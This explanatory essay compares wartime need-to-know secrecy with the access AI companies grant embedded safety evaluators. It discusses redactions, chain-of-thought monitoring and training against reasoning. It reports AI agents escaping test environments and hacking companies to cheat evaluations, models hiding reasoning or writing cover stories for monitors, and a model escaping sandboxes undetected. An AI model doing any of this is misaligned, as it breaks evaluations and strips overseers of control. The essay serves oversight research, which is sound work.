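In 1995 American officials were debating whether a treaty banning nuclear tests should still allow very small ones. JASON studied the question with the help of weapon designers from the nuclear laboratories. It concluded that the United States could have high confidence in its existing weapons without such tests, and President Bill Clinton chose a complete ban that August. The study needed people who were cleared to examine the test data, including some from outside the laboratories, which had an interest in the answer.

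A visiting scientist may also find it easier to object than a colleague would. Slotin's colleagues deferred to his experience, and someone who doesn't work for the program has less reason to defer.

JASON members may see secrets from many programs over a career, so a leak from one member could expose a good deal. Sponsors reduce this risk by deciding what information each study needs, but that also limits what the group can find. JASON normally reviews only what an agency asks it to, so a failing program may go unreviewed if its manager prefers not to ask.

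The sponsor can also end the relationship. In 2002 DARPA dropped JASON after the group refused to accept members the agency had picked, and another Pentagon office took over the contract. The Pentagon ended that contract in 2019, and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories took over as sponsor. An embedded evaluator at an AI company could face a similar problem if the company controlled both the evaluator's access and contract.

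### Checking the open part in public

Some of the science behind a secret project isn't secret, so researchers can submit it to ordinary peer review. Jill Trewhella argued for this at a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Collaboration in National Security and Classified Research* (2005). Unclassified research is reviewed twice, when scientists compete for a grant and when they try to publish. She wanted researchers in secret programs to put their basic ideas and methods through both reviews before applying them to classified work.

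David Mao of the Carnegie Institution gave his own field, high-pressure physics and chemistry, as an example. University scientists in that field took no direct part in classified work, but he said their theoretical knowledge had been very valuable to defense programs.

Outsiders don't need to learn any secrets under this arrangement. But the pattern of published topics can still hint at what a laboratory is working on, and someone has to keep the open and closed parts separate. Trewhella's conditions for success included effective barriers between the two parts and review within each.

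Public review works best for general facts and methods. In peacetime, a journal referee could have checked a paper on how water slows neutrons, but not how much uranium Y-12 was putting in a tank. Public reviewers can therefore check whether a method is sound, but not whether someone has applied it correctly to secret data.

Miriam John of Sandia National Laboratories told the workshop that barriers to outside collaboration, including new rules on foreign visitors and conference attendance, were higher than ever, though her laboratory had worked to keep its visitor programs healthy.

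The Defense Science Board's *Balancing Openness and Security Across the DoD Academic Research Enterprise* (2023) proposed that universities or regions have a designated official with a security clearance who could receive briefings on spying threats. Small universities could share one. The official would pass warnings from the government to researchers, but this arrangement would not give a secret project anyone new to check its work.

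### Companies that work on many programs

A company can hold contracts for many special access programs and still be unable to combine what it learns from them. If it works on fifteen, there are 105 pairs of programs (15 × 14 / 2) in which one team might have solved the other's problem.

On 15 December 2020 Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, made permanent a program that gives some companies broader access to classified information. Nine corporations had taken part in a trial that began in 2016, and the Pentagon expected 20 to 30 to join eventually, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Establishes Program Increasing Contractor Access to Classified Information* (2021). Lord acknowledged in her memo that putting so much work in special access programs made it harder for the department to share critical information and collaborate with companies.

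The program was meant to help companies connect related efforts and aim their own research at what the department needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it also gave access to company security staff, who had been responsible for protecting information they could not see, and to corporate officers, so that the officers could "fulfill their fiduciary responsibilities". An officer with that access might ask why a program like the A-12 was so far over budget.

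Only companies with at least 15 special access contracts could join. A Pentagon spokesperson said the program was also open to smaller and less traditional firms, but few of those are likely to hold that many. A specialist firm with one contract would be excluded, even if its idea might be useful in ten other programs.

The Pentagon's central office for special access programs runs the arrangement. A spokesperson told Serbu and Maucione of Federal News Network that officials had developed it over several years to make sure it was "strong and sustainable", but the department has not published figures for money saved, duplicate work avoided or secrets lost.

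Access within the government has also widened. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 rules, officials can grant "portfolio" access to a significant number of programs at once. They also keep a list of posts whose holders get access to all of the department's special access programs, and the deputy secretary must approve the list each year.

Such lists have not removed the difficulty. In January 2024, Plumb said that special access controls still made it "very difficult to talk back and forth even between components" of the department, Government Executive reported. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) describes a newer plan by the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology to the military, to speed up clearances for start-ups. Faster clearances alone would not give the start-ups' engineers access to any compartment.

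### The duty to share

The most ambitious attempt to loosen need-to-know followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. By March 2000 the CIA had information that Nawaf al-Hazmi, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had flown to Los Angeles, and it knew his associate Khalid al-Mihdhar had an American visa. Nobody put them on a watchlist until late August 2001, less than three weeks before they helped hijack an airliner.

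In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission blamed a "need-to-know" culture and called for a "need-to-share" one. It argued that need-to-know assumes officials can tell in advance who will be able to use a piece of information. Manley had made much the same objection to Groves's request for a list of questions. The commission also noticed that agencies punished people for sharing too much but never for sharing too little.

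Before the September 11 attacks, need-to-know was only one barrier to sharing information. Legal limits on passing intelligence to criminal investigators were another, and officials often thought these limits were stricter than they were. Information also failed to reach people within the same agency. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters about suspicious flight students, but the Minneapolis agents who arrested a flight student the next month had not seen his memo. The 9/11 Commission did not say that better sharing would certainly have stopped the attacks.

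It proposed that agencies separate the content of a report from the details of how they had obtained it, and circulate the most shareable version widely. Readers with a clearance would not automatically see everything, but they could ask for more, and the network would record who had looked at what.

Congress created a Director of National Intelligence in 2004 and made sharing part of the job. In January 2009 the director issued *Intelligence Community Directive 501*, which required agencies to make the information they held searchable by authorized staff in other agencies. The holder of a report now had a "responsibility to provide" it, and the directive set out a procedure for settling disputes over refusals. An order President Obama issued that year let an agency share another agency's document, without asking first, with people who met the access conditions, unless the document's markings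 forbade it.

If the metallurgist had worked for an intelligence agency, these changes would have let her find out that the corrosion report existed, and its holder would have had to defend a refusal to share it.

Analysts who have access to information may still fail to combine it. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. A White House review found that the relevant analysts had access to the information that might have identified him, but nobody had put it together. This was similar to what happened in the hidden profile experiments.

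### After WikiLeaks

The State Department had also shared its diplomatic cables over the military's network for Secret information. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them in 2010, along with hundreds of thousands of military reports, and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents.

Less than 3% of the cables, about 6,700, came from the embassy in Baghdad. Manning's work may also have required cables from neighboring countries, but hardly from every American embassy. Strict need-to-know would probably have prevented most of this loss. A limit on bulk copying could also have prevented much of it while leaving analysts free to search. The commission had also wanted records of who looked at what.

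The government mostly chose to control copying and watch users more closely. The Pentagon disabled writing to discs and portable drives on most computers connected to the Secret network. In October 2011 Obama ordered agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats, and created a task force to help them. The order also required agencies to keep sharing information, and the 2009 directive stayed in force.

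The State Department went further and disconnected its cable database from the Secret network, though people could still reach it through a more restricted Top Secret network. Everyone who relied on the Secret network lost access to the cables, including military staff who had used them properly.

Access to the Top Secret network remained broad. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, began posting secrets from it online in 2022. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need but had not fully reported it.

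The unit had also encouraged its technical staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. Feynman had given his machine operators a lecture for the same reason. The inspector general concluded that the briefings gave the staff more information than they needed to understand their mission, and made people less sure when to question a colleague's need-to-know.

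## How do AI companies restrict access to their models today?

Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT, keep their strongest models for their own staff. In autumn 2026, both agreed to let outside safety evaluators work inside the company and study unreleased models and internal records. Anthropic gives its main evaluator, the nonprofit METR, access close to an employee's. OpenAI gives each of four organizations access for a defined task, which is closer to need-to-know. Both companies can remove confidential information before an evaluator publishes, and Anthropic heavily redacted an assessment that METR published in November.

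### Models that only employees can use

Access to a model can mean several things. A user sends the model questions and gets answers, and the company can cut that person off at any time. Someone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model without the company. Someone who knows how the company trained the model may be able to help a rival build a similar one without having used the original.

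Outsiders cannot use the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. These sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter, so the article is better evidence that the debate exists than of how many employees share the worry.

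Companies sometimes share an unreleased model's results without giving the public access to the model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematics problems. This works well in mathematics because readers can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. But mathematicians outside the company can't give the model their own problems, so employees decide which ones it works on.

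Some people at the companies want to permanently keep future frontier models internal. Mills reports that companies could then share some of the benefit with outsiders through products for science, mathematics and business. Others want the companies to stop training new models.

A model can cause harm even when a company restricts it to internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for that test, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, and Anthropic said they were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters missing safeguards were "potentially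 a factor" in such incidents, though he did not tie them to a specific case.

The Manhattan Project's access lists only had to limit what people could learn and repeat. A short list of users does little to contain an AI agent that can reach the internet itself. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Limiting access also means that fewer people see how the model behaves. Chan suspects that the tests companies publish before a release have not reflected how the companies actually use the model.

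### How evaluators got inside

Outside testing began with the models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent organizations test early versions before release. Their tests of GPT-5 included deception, hacking and planning biology experiments. The testers could learn what a model was able to do, but they couldn't tell from its answers whether the company was monitoring its own agents properly.

Evaluators also gradually got more information about the companies themselves. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees for METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI. The evaluators could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model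 writes out before it answers. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

One small exercise suggests why deeper access is worth having. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Like Feynman with the valve at Oak Ridge, this outsider found something that engineers who knew the systems far better had missed.

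Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also argued that the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument doesn't depend on that interest, though, because nobody can inspect an alarm procedure by sending questions to a model.

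In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access, but the two companies then wrote quite different terms for that access.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would look at the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team this access. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

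The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built.

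OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement says assessors get internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), which is almost the same wording the government uses for need-to-know. These resources can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

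Each of the four organizations has its own subject:

- Apollo is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will have six people at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
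- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

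Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He welcomes the program as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says it does not fulfill Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The main differences are easiest to see side by side:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | A defined subject for each organization |
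| Internal access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Chosen for each assessment; Transluce can ask for more |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak freely only with approved employees |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |
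| What the evaluator can say about removals | What kind of information is missing, and whether removing it was justified | How the removals affected its conclusions |

The two programs also differ in how an evaluator can learn about things nobody planned to show it. A METR researcher at Anthropic who hears about a strange test result can ask the person who ran the test. At OpenAI, if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

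NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several critics of these limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators because "they tell you what you're missing." Manley had the same difficulty when Groves asked him for a complete list of questions about Oak Ridge. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

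Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumor. But it gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that an embedded evaluator is there to collect.

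Transluce accepted a stricter limit. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the most worrying behavior appeared in the internal model, the committee would learn of it but readers of the public report would not, much as only a few members of Congress are told about a waived special access program.

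Transluce secured some protection against undisclosed refusals of access. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI supplies computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends.

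OpenAI also wants time to fix what safety assessors find before they publish it, according to the principles Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. If an assessor discovers how to get past a monitor, early publication could help someone do it, so a short delay is sensible. The case for delay is weaker when an assessor finds that a company's safety claims are wrong, because nobody can exploit that and people may be relying on the claims in the meantime.

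### Fears about what evaluators carry out

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish during negotiations over these terms, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by newer evaluators, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

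The companies feared that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. One person told Reuters that two measures were under discussion. Company employees would watch the embedded evaluators work, and no evaluator could work at two labs at once.

It is reasonable to fear that an evaluator who moves between companies could reveal the secrets of each, like a liaison who belongs to two compartments. She could do this without being disloyal. After months at one company she will know which research ideas failed there, and it would be hard to advise a second company without letting that knowledge show. A rival would save time by not trying those ideas itself.

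Both measures would also have drawbacks. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and could follow the second rule by sending different people to each. But then none of its embedded staff could compare the two companies from the inside, as Tolman could compare the sites he advised Groves about. If both companies had the same gap in their monitoring, each team might assume it was normal practice. A company employee watching the evaluators would learn what they suspected before they had finished investigating, and other employees might talk less freely in front of a colleague.

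A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Figures for how much computing power a company used in training are one example. If a company's models start improving twice as fast, an evaluator who wants to know whether AI is now speeding up the research has to rule out that the company simply bought more chips. She needs the computing figures to do that, and Anthropic lists them among the things it won't publish. Rivals could use the same figures to work out how a company spends its money.

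Some critics doubt that evaluators can stand up to a company that controls their access. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit.

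Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and in them it gave up any veto over publication. That answers part of the objection, but METR still depends on the company. JASON was also formally independent, and DARPA still dropped it in a dispute over who its members should be.

A reliable assessment requires more than access to a model. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests of an unreleased model are particularly hard to repeat because a second group needs the company's permission.

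### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed report to come from such access so far. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. If AI speeds up that work enough, models could improve faster than people can make them safe.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. They put in roughly half a person-year of work, equal to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Six full-time people from Apollo would put in about two person-years during their four months at OpenAI. METR took no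 payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could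 and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

This right was much broader than the categories in the October terms, and METR started the work two months before Anthropic announced those terms. The amount of redaction is therefore weak evidence of how the new terms will work.

Anthropic's reason concerns safety as well as commercial interests. METR was studying what makes AI development faster, and a technique that speeds up research at one company could do the same at others, so publishing it might increase the risk METR was assessing. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any detailed evidence on this subject, because the details that best explain why progress has sped up are useful both to rivals and to readers who want to check METR's conclusion.

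Readers can still check part of what Anthropic reports. METR analyzed Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests, which have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices made in the analysis. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

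The published scores are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is only a little narrower, even though its staff had seen the redacted evidence. This fits METR's remark that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. So the redacted evidence probably doesn't contain a clear answer, though other researchers might have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

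The redactions matter more for predictions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and regrets the redactions on this point. Someone who expects a chip shortage to slow progress soon would want to see what METR saw before changing her mind, but because it is redacted, she has to decide how far to trust METR.

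METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

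In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Using figures from the private version of the report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public version's "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Nobody could have noticed these omissions from the public version alone.

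## How should access to an AI model be limited to a project?

An AI company can give outsiders deep access to a model more safely than the Manhattan Project could share a secret, because they can use the model without taking a copy. Knowledge of how the company trained the model is harder to contain, but outsiders who lack it may draw the wrong conclusions.

Suppose a company gives four outside researchers six months of access to its newest model to find out whether the model conceals its reasoning. Their access is project-scoped, meaning the company limits it to named people, certain functions, one purpose and a fixed period.

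Companies have good reason to want an answer, because a common way of monitoring models may be getting less reliable. They often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, which OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* found could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

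### Published levels of access

The most detailed recent proposal comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They define three levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read answers and chains of thought, including from checkpoints | Topics in the training data, a description of safeguards, short statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
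| AL2 | Also train it on their own data and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also how the company ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also read and change the model's internal activations | Also the makeup of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They think AL1 might suit a minor update, AL3 might suit a model with a large jump in capability, and companies could offer AL2 now. Six months is about six times their minimum period. Some evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week.

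*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) separates access to a model's internals from "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data and internal test results, so a company can grant one without the other. This suits the imaginary team better than Charnock and colleagues' levels, which combine the two, because the team may need every activation but only part of the training record. Charnock and colleagues also let companies mix levels, but their levels do not cover whom evaluators may talk to. Limits on who could talk to whom caused much of the trouble between wartime laboratories.

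### Outputs or internal activations

If the team could see only answers and chains of thought, a leak would reveal little except what the model can do. The team's likely mistake would be to find no concealment and conclude that the model hides nothing. If the model concealed something in one conversation in a thousand, and a careful reader could tell, the team would have about an 86% chance of seeing at least one case in 2,000 transcripts. If the concealment left no trace in the text, reading more transcripts would not help.

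Models can now do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the British institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The best earlier models in the tests managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. A tidy chain of thought is therefore now weaker evidence that the model did no other reasoning.

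Activations are the numbers a model computes to produce each word. Researchers can look for patterns in them that accompany lying, then check whether those patterns appear when the model's written reasoning looks honest. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which similar methods revealed dangerous behavior that questioning the model had not.

A leak could also do more damage. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and with deeper access a skilled attacker might recover some of the weights. The company can greatly reduce this risk by running the team's analyses on its own servers and limiting what the team can take away. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full internal access on a closed model. OpenAI has since agreed to let Goodfire analyze the internals of its models.

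### Training details

During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts. If the grader can read the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. Companies therefore try to hide the chain of thought from the grader, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed it.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in Claude Mythos Preview's training. The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood, an AI safety research group, guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It suggests that someone could have caught the error by inspecting 100 random samples,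 which would have had over a 99.9% chance of finding it. Another error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, partly because its models seemed willing to write down their intention to misbehave. OpenAI then found that its graders had also read some chains of thought, so outsiders who judged the training by the models' outputs had been wrong.

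In the closest real case to the imaginary team's project, OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its investigation. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the reviewer struggled to judge the main claims because crucial facts were missing. OpenAI's staff then added answers to the most important questions but left out how much reinforcement learning the company had done, because that was commercially sensitive.

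The missing figure, the size of the whole run, mattered because even a tiny share of a very large run might be enough to change what a model writes. The faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI's tests could not rule out that reading the reasoning had changed 1% of those scores. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens (pieces of words), in which case up to 1.5 billion could have been affected.

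OpenAI offered a comparison instead of the figure. All but one of its experiments on this kind of training had used more affected samples than any of the released models, and most found no harm. A company can share such a comparison without revealing the size of its training run. But the experiments had measured things like how confident the written reasoning sounded, not whether a model would stop mentioning a rare wish for power. OpenAI's answer was true, but it could have reassured readers too much, as with du Pont's questions to the Chicago laboratory.

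The imaginary team should therefore see the real figure and publish only the comparison, because the figure itself would help rivals. The team will also need more than the reinforcement learning records. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that a stronger base model and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what it writes.

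### Earlier versions of the model

If the finished model never mentions its graders, it may never have reasoned about them, or it may have stopped writing that reasoning down during training. Researchers at OpenAI recommend studying such reasoning throughout training because it may not stay readable in the chain of thought.

If the company saved 64 checkpoints and the remarks disappeared at one point and never returned, the team could find that point by testing about six checkpoints, halving the remaining range each time. Someone could then look up what had changed in training at that point. With only the first and last checkpoints, the team would know that the remarks had disappeared but not why. The team may also need the previous model. Redwood's reviewer notes that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could have learned to leave things out from an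 older one.

Early checkpoints may lack the training that makes a finished model refuse dangerous requests, so anyone who stole a team member's login could do more harm with them. A rival who got hold of a long series could also learn which training steps worked. The company can keep all the checkpoints on its servers and let the team open a few at a time. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo gets "selected" checkpoints from OpenAI. A company that made the selection alone could accidentally leave out the part of training that mattered to the project, so the team should choose which checkpoints to open.

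### Company staff and other outside teams

In conversation, staff can point the team to records it would not have thought to request, such as those of a group whose tasks still used an old grader. But conversations are the hardest kind of access to control, because a company can't make a visitor forget what she heard about next year's model.

Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate an evaluation, which would save staff time. If every question had to go through that person, though, the team would wait whenever she was busy, as Los Alamos waited for Groves. A month of waiting would use up a sixth of the project. The company could instead let the team talk to anyone who trained or monitors this model, and put future models off limits.

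Other outside teams may be studying a related question. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo would need to know if Transluce found a fault in a test that Apollo relied on.

Suppose two teams each have a 30% chance of missing a real problem. If they use independent methods, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they rely on the same faulty test, both could miss it 30% of the time, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

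Teams that talk too early may settle on the same method, as people did in some of the network experiments. The imaginary team could work alone for two months and then compare data and methods with the others, or the company could give one reviewer access to both projects. A leak between teams at the same company would usually add little to what they already know. Contact with a rival company's team is riskier, because know-how could pass between the companies. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include cooling-off periods. Teams at rival companies could still discuss general test methods, which reveal little about either company's training.

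### What the team publishes

The risk of publishing depends on the finding. Reporting how often the model concealed something would help an attacker very little, but a prompt that reliably made it hide its plans would justify a short delay in publication.

Withholding evidence has a downside too, because readers then have to trust the conclusion. Redwood's reviewer considered three ways to read OpenAI's account. A reader who assumed the missing evidence was favorable would find the account very reasonable. One who ignored claims without published evidence would find it somewhat weaker. One who suspected OpenAI had chosen its evidence to persuade would not find it convincing at all. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, but thought its evidence removed only about 80% of the extra worry the accident had caused.

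Apollo's terms are a partial answer to this problem, since OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

A team can sometimes publish a useful method without giving away the model it studied. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. Monitoring improved in all three models tested, whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor. Other companies can try the method on their own models.

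### A secret compared with a usable model

A company can let a project team use a model on its servers without giving the team a copy, however many questions they ask. It can log every request and close the accounts on the project's last day. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically. Access to a document can't be fully withdrawn in this way, because a metallurgist who has read a corrosion report still knows what it said.

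Findings about a model are also easier to separate from what the company is protecting. At Y-12, the physics behind the safety warning was part of what the Army wanted to keep at Los Alamos. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from a report that it conceals its reasoning in 2% of tests.

These differences apply to the model's weights, but not to what the team learns about its training. A visitor who has learned which training methods failed is in the same position as the metallurgist. The lessons of the Manhattan Project therefore apply most directly to training records and conversations, and the company can allow freer use of the model itself.

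Developers who read the logs could learn what the team suspects and fix the particular examples under study before the team reported the general problem. To prevent this, a security group could hold the logs and release them to developers only if it suspected a violation.

A model can also act, unlike a classified report. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and set up real-time monitoring.

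Monitoring may not be enough. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest of the institute's simulated sandboxes without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, the kind an outside team might receive.

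### The case for public release

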